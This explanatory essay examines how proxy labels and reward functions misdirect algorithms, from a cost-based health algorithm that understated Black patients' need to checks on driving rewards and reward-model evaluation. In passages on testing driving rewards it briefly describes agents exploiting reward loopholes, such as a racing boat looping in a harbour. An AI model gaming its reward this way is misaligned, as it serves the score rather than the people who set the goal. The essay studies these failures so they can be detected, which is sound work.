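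The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

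Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar medical costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and in the top 5% of scores they were $35,541 and $34,059. This similarity in costs at a given score is called calibration, one of several fairness criteria that usually cannot all be met at once. But the score substantially understated how sick Black patients were compared with White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

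The two results are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust between patients and doctors. When equally ill groups differ in spending, an accurate prediction of spending cannot also be an accurate measure of illness.

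To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at that threshold were equally ill. The share of patients above the threshold who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That widely quoted figure is probably an upper estimate of how far a new label could raise the share, because the simulation never moved sicker White patients above the threshold.

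In a second experiment, the researchers trained three new models in the same way but on different labels, then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest. One label was avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of total costs captured | Share of avoidable costs captured | Share of chronic conditions captured | Black patients in top group |
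|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The patients selected by the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for about a quarter less of total spending than those selected by the model trained on total costs, and nearly twice as many of them were Black. The two groups accounted for almost the same share of avoidable costs, so a hospital that wanted to prevent emergencies could have compared the models on that measure and found little reason to prefer either.

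Doctors had the final say over most enrolments, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and left the rest of the system as it was. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. In 2019 they planned to put improved labels into a future version of the product.

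The case has since changed how people check health algorithms. In 2020 Congress asked a federal agency to review health algorithms based on race and ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, which cites the cost software as an example of the problem. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) makes the choice of label a standard question for reviewers. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports a method that could identify the least biased of the three labels using a sample of 1,024 patients. But in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Liu, Raji and colleagues still describe widely deployed tools as predicting cost. They attribute this to the available data rather than to naivety, because hospitals collect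 much of their data for billing and cost is what the records contain.

### When the label measures something else

The cost of a patient's care is a poor label for medical need because it also depends on access to care. Arrests are a poor label for crime for a similar reason, since they depend on where the police are as well as on what people do. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model more information can make it worse in such cases.

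Suppose the police make an arrest for one offence in two in a heavily policed district, and for one in ten elsewhere. Two people, one from each area, each have two past arrests. The person from the heavily policed district has probably committed about 4 offences, and the other about 20. Suppose also that the average is 10 offences in both places, and that each person's rate of offending moves halfway back to the average over time.

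| | Past arrests | Likely past offences | Expected future offences | Expected future arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed district | 2 | 4 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Elsewhere | 2 | 20 | 15 | 1.5 |

A model that uses only the number of past arrests gives both people the same score. If it also uses the district, it predicts arrests better but ranks the two people in the wrong order for crime.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a general rule for a feature Z that enters the prediction linearly. Leaving Z out improves predictions of the true outcome whenever

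Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs

on average, where X stands for the other features. A designer can calculate the second covariance from the data but must usually make an assumption about the first, because nobody has recorded Y. The researchers tried the idea on 25,918 felony arrests in an American county, but had to simulate who went on to offend. Whether the model without location did better depended on what they assumed about crime in heavily policed areas. If a label differs from the truth only by independent random error, the usual advice to include more data still holds.

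They tested the health case more directly, using a synthetic version of the hospital data released by the 2019 team. Both of their models predicted cost, but one left out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size, this simpler model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it enrolled more Black patients. A health service that has only cost data can therefore limit the harm by choosing which inputs its model uses.

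### When past decisions shape the label

A label may measure the right thing under the wrong circumstances. Workers on American child welfare hotlines decide whether to "screen in" a report, which leads to an investigation and possibly to services for the family. They need to know the risk to the child if they do nothing. Their records show what happened after earlier workers had made their choices. Consider two invented types of family, with a new report to the hotline as the label:

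| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Share that workers screened in | 80% | 20% |
| New report after screening in | 10% | 25% |
| New report after screening out | 50% | 25% |
| New report in the records as a whole | 18% | 25% |

A model trained on all the records predicts higher risk for type B. If workers follow it, they will turn away type A families, whose recorded rate is low because they received help.

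Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this problem decision dependency. Let T = 1 if a family was screened in and T = 0 if not, and let Y(0) be the outcome if workers do nothing. The workers need E[Y(0) | X], but the full records give E[Y | X]. One remedy is to train only on families whom workers screened out, since

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

under certain conditions. Workers must have screened out some families of every kind, and among families with the same recorded features their choices must have been unrelated to the risk. Suppose a worker turned down a report after a reassuring phone call that never entered the record. The model will then underestimate the risk for families who look the same on paper but would not have given such reassuring answers.

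Sometimes the records leave out relevant cases entirely. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes a project to find patients at risk of coeliac disease in a general clinic. The model predicted test results well, but the data scientist then realised that the patients with test results had already looked ill to their doctors, whereas the clinic wanted to screen everyone. The team found no way round this and abandoned the project.

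### When the label leaves something out

Even a perfectly measured label can leave out things that the decision maker values, which are called omitted payoffs. American judges use risk scores to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and the label is typically a missed court date or a new arrest. Detention prevents nearly all such events, so a system that only minimised them would detain everyone. Judges must also consider the defendant's liberty, which the label does not record.

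Housing officials value several things. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Johnson and Zhang, which found that American rules for prioritizing housing vouchers combined health needs, local ties and traditional ideas about who deserves help. A model could predict with perfect accuracy who will become homeless again and still serve only part of the rules' purpose. Correcting measurement errors would not fix this, because officials would first have to say what else they value and how much.

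### How data scientists choose a label

Guerdan and colleagues found that data scientists usually start from the data they have, although textbooks on measurement advise defining a concept and designing a measure for it before collecting data. The researchers interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, between September and December 2023. Each described a past project and then worked on an invented one, such as identifying students at academic risk. The interviewers asked which of several recorded outcomes would make a good target, showed charts of how well models could predict each one, and asked again.

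The participants in Guerdan and colleagues' study weighed validity (whether the label captures the concept) against predictive performance, simplicity, the resources required, and how easily the label would transfer to other places. They treated validity as flexible and sometimes accepted a weaker label because the stakes seemed low or because they thought they could compensate for it elsewhere. Several had fixed cut-offs for predictive performance, and one required at least a 70% probability that the model would rank a random positive case above a random negative one. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that performance is easier to enforce because it comes as a single number, while a judgement of validity needs several kinds of evidence.

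Predicting a stand-in can push a project towards whatever is easiest to predict. One participant wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease. When that proved difficult, the participant switched to kidney function, which was closely related to blood measurements the model already used as inputs. The new model scored better, but it was unclear how much its predictions added to the information in those inputs. The participant accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter about a model for clinical use.

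Working closely with the data also exposed faults that teams might have missed in planning. The developer of an essay-scoring tool used the field's most common performance measure, then noticed that the resulting model almost never gave the top mark, even to students who rewrote an essay dozens of times. A participant working with veterinary records revised the definitions of animal diseases 20 or 30 times with clinicians, looking for misclassified cases in each round. Another participant's team could get proper reading tests from only a few schools, so it predicted reading ability from an early online lesson and checked the predictions against the tests it had. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend a similar approach when the true outcome is too expensive to collect for everyone.

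The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, and the participants were describing their own work. The interviews are good evidence of how such trade-offs arise but cannot show how often they lead to a harmful product.

### Asking a language model to choose

Data scientists now delegate some of these choices to language models. In an Anthropic study cited by Zhang and Coston, 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour. Zhang and Coston therefore tested whether language models would notice that past decisions had shaped a label.

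Eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic received a problem description, a list of variables and ten rows of data, and were asked for code and an explanation. The tasks concerned child welfare, care management and job training. In each, the correct target was the outcome a person could expect without the intervention. Seven versions of the prompt ranged from no hint to a full specification of the target, assumptions and procedure. Claude Opus 4.8, itself one of the 11 models, graded the 9,240 responses. On a sample from the newer models, its grades for the code matched a human author's in 104 of 105 cases. The table shows the percentage of responses whose code used a suitable procedure.

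| Models | Prompt | Child welfare | Care management | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested in August 2026 | No hint | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Newer, available in September | No hint | 23 | 2 | 78 |
| Tested in August 2026 | Describes the setting | 51 | 57 | 51 |
| Newer, available in September | Describes the setting | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Tested in August 2026 | Full specification | 99 | 100 | 99 |
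| Newer, available in September | Full specification | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The prompt that described the setting explained in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and when people would use the predictions, but did not name the target. That description was enough for the newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Their high score on job training without a hint may overstate their ability, because researchers have studied cause and effect with that dataset for decades, and the models may have learned from the literature.

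Without a hint, the newer models mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not deal with it in the code in 57% of their child welfare responses. Most of these responses (63 of 86) included an explicit warning that the code did not estimate what the risk would be without intervention. An analyst who ran the code without reading the explanation would have missed that warning and received a working model of the wrong quantity.

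Zhang and Coston tested for this one fault. Their care management task used cost as the outcome, though they noted that it is an imperfect proxy for need. A response could therefore pass by correctly predicting what a patient would cost without the programme, and still repeat the mistake the 2019 study exposed, which was using cost as a stand-in for need.

### Is a better label enough?

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that "label biases are fixable". They had removed most of the disparity by changing one column of data, the label, without a new statistical method or changes to the manufacturer's other data or training process. Even the original label had been a reasonable choice, since the programme was partly meant to save money. If such a small change can do this much, abandoning prediction because of a bad label would mean losing a useful tool. Someone has to decide who gets the limited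 places, and the doctors in the study had done little to correct the score.

The argument assumes that the patients with the greatest need will benefit most from the programme, as Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge. Liu, Raji and colleagues argue that prediction often answers the wrong question, because a policy goal usually concerns what an action would change. If Y is a harm, such as an emergency admission, and Y(1) is the outcome with help, the two rules are

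help by risk: E[Y(0) | X] > t

help by effect: E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > t

where t is a threshold set by the budget. Suppose the programme has one place left:

| | Risk without the programme | Risk with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Patient B | 40% | 15% | 25 points |

A model with a perfect label for need would choose patient A, who has the greater need, although patient B would benefit five times as much. People can also use the same score to choose between different actions. A judge might respond to a predicted risk of missing a court date by detaining someone, ordering electronic monitoring or offering support, and the prediction does not indicate which would work.

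*Against Predictive Optimization*, a 2023 paper by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, challenges the legitimacy of systems that make decisions about people by optimising predictive accuracy. As Zhang and Coston summarise it, the paper identifies harms and limitations that recur across such systems and argues that developers must justify their use. On this view, choosing a better label is not enough to justify a system. An agency might do more good by paying for more places in a programme than by ranking people more precisely for the few it has.

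Targeting by effect also has difficulties. It requires estimating what would happen to each person with and without help, but the records contain only one of the two outcomes. Many people also think the sickest or most vulnerable should come first even if others would gain more. Liu, Raji and colleagues accept this as a legitimate reason to target by risk, provided the organisation states it openly. Staff may also ignore the advice. In a large pilot that Liu, Raji and colleagues describe, a tool recommended employment programmes to caseworkers according to the programmes' estimated effect on each jobseeker, and the caseworkers mostly disregarded the recommendations.

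Prediction systems have had mixed results in practice. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. An observational study of a system in Wisconsin that predicts which pupils will drop out suggested little or no benefit. In an outside evaluation, a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of cases and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. However, deaths fell after a hospital introduced a different system. These comparisons do not settle the dispute, partly because the Georgia State trial tested the advice and the data together and so cannot show how much the predictions contributed.

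A more direct test would offer places in a care programme at random to patients with different levels of predicted need and measure how much each group's health improved. If the sickest patients gained most, a better label for need would be enough to direct help to the right patients. If all groups gained equally, or patients with moderate need gained most, choosing patients by even a perfect label would direct help to the wrong people, unless the health service had chosen to put the sickest first. A further trial could compare selection by cost, by need and by estimated effect with spending the same money on extra places. The 84% reduction cannot replace these trials, because it measures how ill patients with the same score were, not how much the programme helped them.

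## Can an objective be tested by comparing its rankings with people's?

Trials of this kind can take years, and developers need to judge an objective before they train a system on it. They can do this by comparing the objective's rankings with people's. Passengers who scored a drive out of 100 would use the scale differently, but most could say which of two drives was better. If nearly everyone ranks drive A above drive B and the objective gives B the higher score, the tester has found a flaw in the objective without training anything.

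### Eight checks on rewards for driving

Knox and colleagues included this comparison in a set of checks in 2021. They collected 19 publications from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its task, so they wrote to the researchers for the missing details.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Meaning | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
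| Shaping | Hints that may change which behaviour is best | Flaw | None of the 8 closely studied papers that used hints showed they were safe |
| Preference order | The reward reverses a ranking on which people agree | Flaw | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people do | Flaw | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | A trained agent repeats bad behaviour that earns reward | Flaw | No catastrophic cases |
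| Missing attributes | The reward omits an outcome people care about, such as comfort | Warning | Not counted |
| Redundant attributes | The reward counts one harm twice, for example as a collision and as a repair bill | Warning | Not counted |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until a particular agent behaved well | Warning | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the task | Warning | 9 of 10 papers |

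One test of the preference order compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Both outcomes could be scored under nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score.

None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. A car could have met even the strictest standard while crashing about 2,000 times as often as those teenagers. One of the nine came from a racing game, where road standards do not apply. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but the gap is so wide that the comparison would hold even if the estimate were far off.

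One reason to keep crash penalties mild is that an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move if the penalty is too large. Knox and colleagues reply that this is a training problem and should not change how the task is defined. Designers could start with an agent that already drives fairly well, or gradually raise the penalty to its true value.

### How many crashes does a reward tolerate?

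The test of risk tolerance uses a gamble. Suppose a car can stay parked, or it can set off and either arrive or crash halfway. The reward's indifference point is the chance of success, p, at which setting off and staying parked have the same expected score:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

With a reward of 1 per kilometre and a penalty of 10 for a crash, a successful 10 km trip scores 10, a crash at the halfway point scores 5 − 10 = −5, and staying parked scores 0. Driving and staying parked have the same expected score when p, the probability of a successful trip, is one third. At that probability, three trips produce on average one arrival and two crashes over 20 km, or one crash per 10 km.

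| Crash penalty | Score of a crash | Chance of success at indifference | Kilometres per crash at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | none: a crash outscores parking | 4 |
| 10 | −5 | 33% | 10 |
| 100 | −95 | 90.5% | 100 |
| 500,000 | −499,995 | 99.998% | 500,000 |

The penalty always equals the number of kilometres per crash, because under this reward the total score is

kilometres driven − penalty × number of crashes

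and this reaches zero when the kilometres per crash equal the penalty. A ministry that would accept one crash per 500,000 km can therefore read off the penalty it needs, and can see that a penalty of 10 is too small by a factor of 50,000. Rewards with more terms need more arithmetic, but the tester still needs only three scores.

Comparing gambles can also expose faults that comparing single drives would miss. Knox and colleagues consider a reward equal to the share of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway and a taxi that completes half its trips and cancels the rest both average 0.5, but the researchers would much rather have the one that cancels.

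### Driving objectives since 2021

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards other than these eight checks, and described them as hard to apply by hand. Nobody can check every traffic situation for bad behaviour that a reward might encourage. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes writing the reward as a formal model, so that software can verify its properties before training.

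Some newer reward terms change the scores in the crash test but do not ensure that an objective passes it. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for every time step without a collision. A parked car also receives this bonus, so staying parked may score higher than crashing, but it may also score higher than a careful drive that ends sooner.

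The standard measure in NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short planned paths in recorded traffic, deals with crashes more directly. Its Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS) has the form

score = (product of safety scores) × (weighted average of the other scores)

*Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that a zero on any safety rule makes the whole score zero. A car that causes a collision therefore scores lower than a parked car, which still earns marks for comfort and lane keeping.

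A planner can still crash in many scenes and get a high average score. Suppose the other scores are progress, comfort and three more, all with equal weight. A parked car that loses only the mark for progress scores 0.8, while a planner that drives perfectly in 85% of scenes and crashes in the other 15% scores 0.85. The actual weights differ, but the example shows how a measure can pass the preference test and still fail the test of risk tolerance.

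EPDMS can also penalise good driving. In *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025), the trained human drivers recorded in the benchmark's two sets of scenes averaged EPDMS scores of only 0.92 and 0.90. They lost marks mainly for progress and lane keeping. A car scores zero for lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the lane's centre for over two seconds, as a driver might when passing a stopped van.

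Song and colleagues then took scenes where the human driver had lost such marks and paired the human's path with an alternative. EPDMS agreed with the annotator's preference in 41.4% of 1,166 test pairs. Random guessing would be expected to score 50%, but the researchers chose scenes that were hard for the measure, so the figure does not describe ordinary traffic. They also trained a model that takes images and text as input to compare the paths, and it agreed with the annotator in 76.0% of the pairs. Always choosing the human's path would have scored 78.2%, because the annotator preferred it in 912 pairs.

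*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) kept the rules but trained a model to decide which of them matter in a given scene. The model can ignore lane keeping when a car has to pass roadworks, for example. On 862 pairs from the same benchmark, after ambiguous cases were removed, it agreed with the preferred path in 82.8%, compared with 56.5% for EPDMS. A smaller version agreed in 58.8% before its final stage of training and 80.6% afterwards. That stage rewarded it for matching preferences, which is also what the test measures, so most of its advantage over EPDMS came from training for the test.

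### A score for agreement

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient turns many such comparisons into one number. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define it as

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀) × (P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If 8 pairs agree, 2 disagree and there are no ties, the score is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If there are five more pairs that the person ranks but the reward ties, the score falls to 6/√(15 × 10) ≈ 0.49.

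The coefficient requires people's rankings for comparison, not a true reward. It also stays the same if a designer multiplies the reward by a positive number or adds potential-based shaping, as long as the compared runs start from the same mix of situations and continue indefinitely.

In a driving example from the 2025 paper, a reward gives 10 to a successful drive, 0 to a parked car and −50 to a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected score of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. The four options form six pairs, and the reward ranks the other five correctly, so its coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The wrong ranking could kill somebody, but it lowers the coefficient no more than misranking two routes that differ by a minute would. A tester therefore needs to see the list of disagreements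 as well as the score.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who work with reinforcement learning. The participants repeatedly chose between two rewards for an agent that had to find food and water in a small grid. They picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw a chart of the rankings as well. The "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the same measure that decided which agent was better, so the study shows that people can use a reliable ranking but did not test whether real experts supply one.

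Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used a real person's judgements and a harder task. Another 11 practitioners set the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents landed on the target in 63% of attempts when the designers had seen the coefficient, and in 20% when they had not. The two groups had only six and five designers, with standard errors of 18 and 20 points and a one-sided p-value of 0.042. The result is encouraging but could easily change in a larger study. Designers with the coefficient still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, so the work was also slow.

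The researchers therefore turned the coefficient into a loss function, so that a computer could find the weights. This saves labour, but once training has maximised agreement with a set of comparisons, a high score on them is no longer independent evidence, so the tester needs new comparisons.

### Distances between reward functions

A tester can compare two reward functions directly, without asking anyone to watch a drive. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because a reward in euros and the same reward in cents differ numerically but produce identical behaviour. A useful distance measure has to ignore differences that do not affect how the rewards rank policies.

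Adam Gleave and colleagues (2021) proposed such a distance, called EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It first strips out any potential-based shaping, then calculates the correlation ρ between what remains of the two rewards:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the rewards are equivalent and 1 if they are exact opposites. A small distance also limits how much an agent can lose by acting optimally under the wrong reward. The result depends on which mix of situations and actions the tester chooses for the correlation. In the earlier example with one disastrous action, the correlation was 0.79, which gives a distance of about 0.3. If the tester leaves that action out, the distance is 0.

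Joar Skalse and colleagues developed a family of distances called STARC, published in 2024, with a stronger guarantee. These distances also ignore differences between rewards that average out over the possible results of an action. They then put both rewards on the same scale and measure how far apart they are. Consider every case in which an agent switches to a policy that the proxy rates at least as highly as the old one, and find the largest resulting loss in true value. STARC guarantees that

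L × d ≤ (largest loss) / (best true value − worst true value) ≤ U × d

where d is the distance, and L and U are positive constants that depend on the environment. A small distance therefore rules out a large loss, and a large distance means that some switch would do real harm. This gives a degree to the yes-or-no question of whether a proxy is hackable. The guarantee is only as useful as the constants, because a large U can leave room for a serious loss at a small distance. Calculating the distance exactly also requires knowing how the environment responds to each action.

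A more basic difficulty for public policy is that both methods compare a proxy with a true reward. A ministry needs a proxy for safe driving because it cannot write down the true reward. The distances are more useful to researchers who build test environments with a known reward, or to auditors checking whether a supplier's new reward differs materially from the one they approved.

Rankings can also help choose which questions to ask people. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) start with many rewards that fit the answers so far, then pick the comparison whose answer should bring the remaining rewards closest together. This avoids questions about differences that would not change the ranking of behaviour. They add that the distance between rewards should be measured in situations like those where the system will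 be used, even if people answer questions about a simulator.

### Do accurate reward models train better systems?

Language model developers routinely run ranking tests on reward models. Each prompt in a reward-model benchmark comes with a better and a worse answer, and a reward model's accuracy is the share of prompts for which it scores the better answer higher. Buyers and researchers would like to use this accuracy to predict how good a language model will be after training on the reward.

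In controlled experiments, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Xueru Wen and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak positive relation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce language models of quite different quality. *RewardBench 2* (Saumya Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports a closer relation for best-of-n sampling. A high score was less informative for reinforcement learning, because an accurate reward model could still give poor results if it came from a different model family than the model being trained.

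Part of the explanation comes from *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, in which Noam Razin and colleagues (2025) prove that training can be extremely slow if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the language model currently produces, even if it ranks them perfectly. For example, a reward model that gives every good answer 0.51 and every bad one 0.50 has an accuracy of 100%. Under the KL penalty described earlier, with β = 1, a good and a bad answer that start out equally likely would end up at 50.25% and 49.75%. A less accurate reward model with wider gaps can therefore train a language model better. The same reward model may also separate one language model's answers well but barely separate another's, so no single accuracy figure can describe it. The supporting experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but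 the proof does not depend on size.

Racing experiments by Muslimani and colleagues in 2026 show that rewards fitted to the same comparisons can lead to different driving performance. They used two different loss functions to fit rewards to 1,429 comparisons of lap times. Agents trained on one reward averaged 271 seconds a lap and failed to finish with about 1 of the 552 car models, while agents trained on the other averaged 278 seconds and failed with 11.

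For road driving, the forecast remains largely untested. Sun and colleagues say one way to validate a driving measure is to check whether training with it improves performance, but they don't do this because they consider it costly and often impractical. They have not yet used their own measure as a reward.

### Whose rankings count?

A high agreement score means that an objective matches the preferences of the people who supplied the rankings. In another racing experiment, the researchers derived one set of comparisons that favoured aggressive driving and another that favoured timid driving. The reward fitted to the aggressive set had almost no penalty for collisions and a weight of 2.7 on overtaking. The one fitted to the timid set had a collision penalty of 2.4 and no reward for overtaking. Each reward fits the comparisons it was derived from, and the method cannot determine which one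 a transport ministry should adopt.

The published tests often rely on the judgments of very few people. Song and colleagues had one researcher judge all their test pairs and did not measure whether others would have agreed. One of the 2026 paper's authors judged all 148 pairs for the spacecraft. Some training data came from language models instead of people, and language models are also inconsistent. When Song and colleagues swapped the order of the two paths given to their trained model, the model changed its choice in 18% of cases.

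When people disagree, an objective cannot score 100%. If they split 75 to 25 on every pair, the best an objective can do is side with the majority every time, which matches a randomly chosen person 75% of the time. An agreement rate of 82.8% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. Discarding ambiguous pairs raises the rate but also removes the cases that require a policy choice.

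Majorities can even contradict themselves. Suppose three people rank a fast route A, a scenic route B and a quiet route C:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | A | B | C |
| Cyclist | B | C | A |
| Resident | C | A | B |

Two of the three people prefer route A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. An objective that gives each route a number can match at most two of these three majorities, so its coefficient is at most (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33. Collecting more comparisons from the same people would not remove the need for somebody to decide whose interests take priority on a residential street.

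Knox and colleagues mostly avoid this difficulty by choosing pairs that any reasonable group would rank the same way, such as a parked car and a crash. This limits what the test can establish, but it makes a failure hard to dispute. Ranking tests are therefore more convincing for rejecting objectives than for certifying them.

### Pairs that the sample leaves out

An objective that agrees with people on a sample of pairs may not agree with them on the outputs that an optimiser finds. For example, an objective might rank 999 of 1,000 possible answers to a question perfectly but put the worst answer at the top. Of the 499,500 possible pairs, it would misorder only the 999 that include the worst answer. Its accuracy would be 99.8% and its Kendall coefficient 0.996, yet a system that maximises it would give the worst answer every time.

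A tester who draws 100 pairs at random has about an 82% chance of never seeing the bad answer. A larger sample helps, but slowly. If 300 random pairs all agree, the tester can be about 95% confident that the objective gets fewer than 1% of such pairs wrong, but optimisation may lead to exactly the answers that the objective misranks. The same weakness made a high correlation misleading for proxies.

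Testers can choose better pairs by sampling behaviour that differs in kind, as Muslimani and colleagues advise in their 2025 study. They produced such behaviour by partly training agents on several different rewards. In their grid task, scores from 12 varied trajectories closely tracked scores from 1,200. The grid is small and has few ways to fail, so a dozen drives would not be enough to test an objective for city driving.

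Knox and colleagues suggest starting from what a trained agent does. If it behaves badly, the tester edits the trajectory as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour and scores both versions with the reward function. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. For the racing boat, the tester would compare the endless loops in the harbour with a run that leaves it and finishes the course. The method finds only faults that the current agent has already exploited, so testers have to repeat it whenever a more capable agent replaces the old one.

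### Systems without trajectories

A classifier has no drives to compare, and comparing its predictions one at a time would reveal little, since everyone prefers a right answer to a wrong one. The harder choices appear in whole sets of decisions. Suppose two systems each read 1,000 scans, of which 10 show cancer:

| | Missed cancers | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2 | 30 | 32 |
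| System B | 5 | 5 | 10 |

An objective that counts errors ranks B first. Many patients would choose A, which finds three more cancers but raises 25 more false alarms. The two systems are equally good only if a missed cancer is as bad as 25/3, or about 8.3, false alarms. A hospital could ask doctors and patients about that ratio, just as a ministry could ask how many kilometres per crash it will accept.

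Such a test would have to score the whole effective objective, not just the training loss. It would also need an equivalent of the parked car. For a hospital, this might be the current service without the system, so that people could say when using the system is worse than not using it. The test would also need batches from changed conditions, such as another hospital's scanner, to expose shortcuts.

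Comparing whole batches is demanding, but Sun and colleagues used an easier task, in which annotators watched single clips of driving and said whether the behaviour was reasonable. A good measure should score reasonable clips above unreasonable ones. The 1,083 test clips, of which 23.3% were failures, give about 209,000 pairs of one reasonable and one unreasonable clip. EPDMS ranked about 58% of these pairs correctly and the new measure about 79%, although the researchers had again selected clips in which human drivers scored badly under the rules. The same question would work for a single email suggestion or chatbot answer. Judging outputs one at a time would miss harms that appear only across many of them, such as a gradual loss of variety in people's writing.

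People can also rank only what they see. A doctor shown two lists of patients for a care programme could say which list contained sicker people, if the records described their illnesses, but could not tell from the lists which patients would recover faster with the extra care.

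## Can an objective be tested against the outcomes it is meant to bring about?

Finding out whether extra care helps patients recover requires measuring their recovery. Two older fields have long experience of using a substitute measure when an outcome is slow or impossible to measure directly. Educational and psychological testers ask whether a score measures what it is said to measure, and medical statisticians ask whether a treatment that improves a laboratory reading also helps the patient.

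### What makes a score valid

Suppose a university gives each applicant a score for academic success, calculated from school grades and an entrance test. Nobody can observe academic success directly, so the university has to argue that the score measures it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) combines ideas from education, psychology and political science into a set of checks for such arguments. It treats construct validity, the extent to which a score measures what it is meant to measure, as a matter of degree.

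A score should at least be stable when the thing it measures has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose official effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability hardly changes that fast, so the score was probably measuring something else.

Content validity is the extent to which a score covers the whole construct and nothing else. If academic success includes finishing the degree and learning to write well, first-year grades cover only part of it. People disagree about what success is, so the university has to say which version it means before anyone can judge the coverage. The formula matters too, because adding up grades and test results with fixed weights assumes that a good test result makes up for poor grades at the same rate for every applicant.

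Convergent validity means that the score agrees with other measures of the same construct, such as tutors' assessments. Those other measures need to be sound too. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two crime-risk scores based on arrests would probably agree, which would hide the gap between arrests and crimes.

A score has discriminant validity if it does not correlate with other constructs more strongly than it should. Some correlation between academic success and parents' income is expected, because wealthier parents can pay for tuition. But if the university's score correlated more strongly with income than with degree results, it would mostly measure income.

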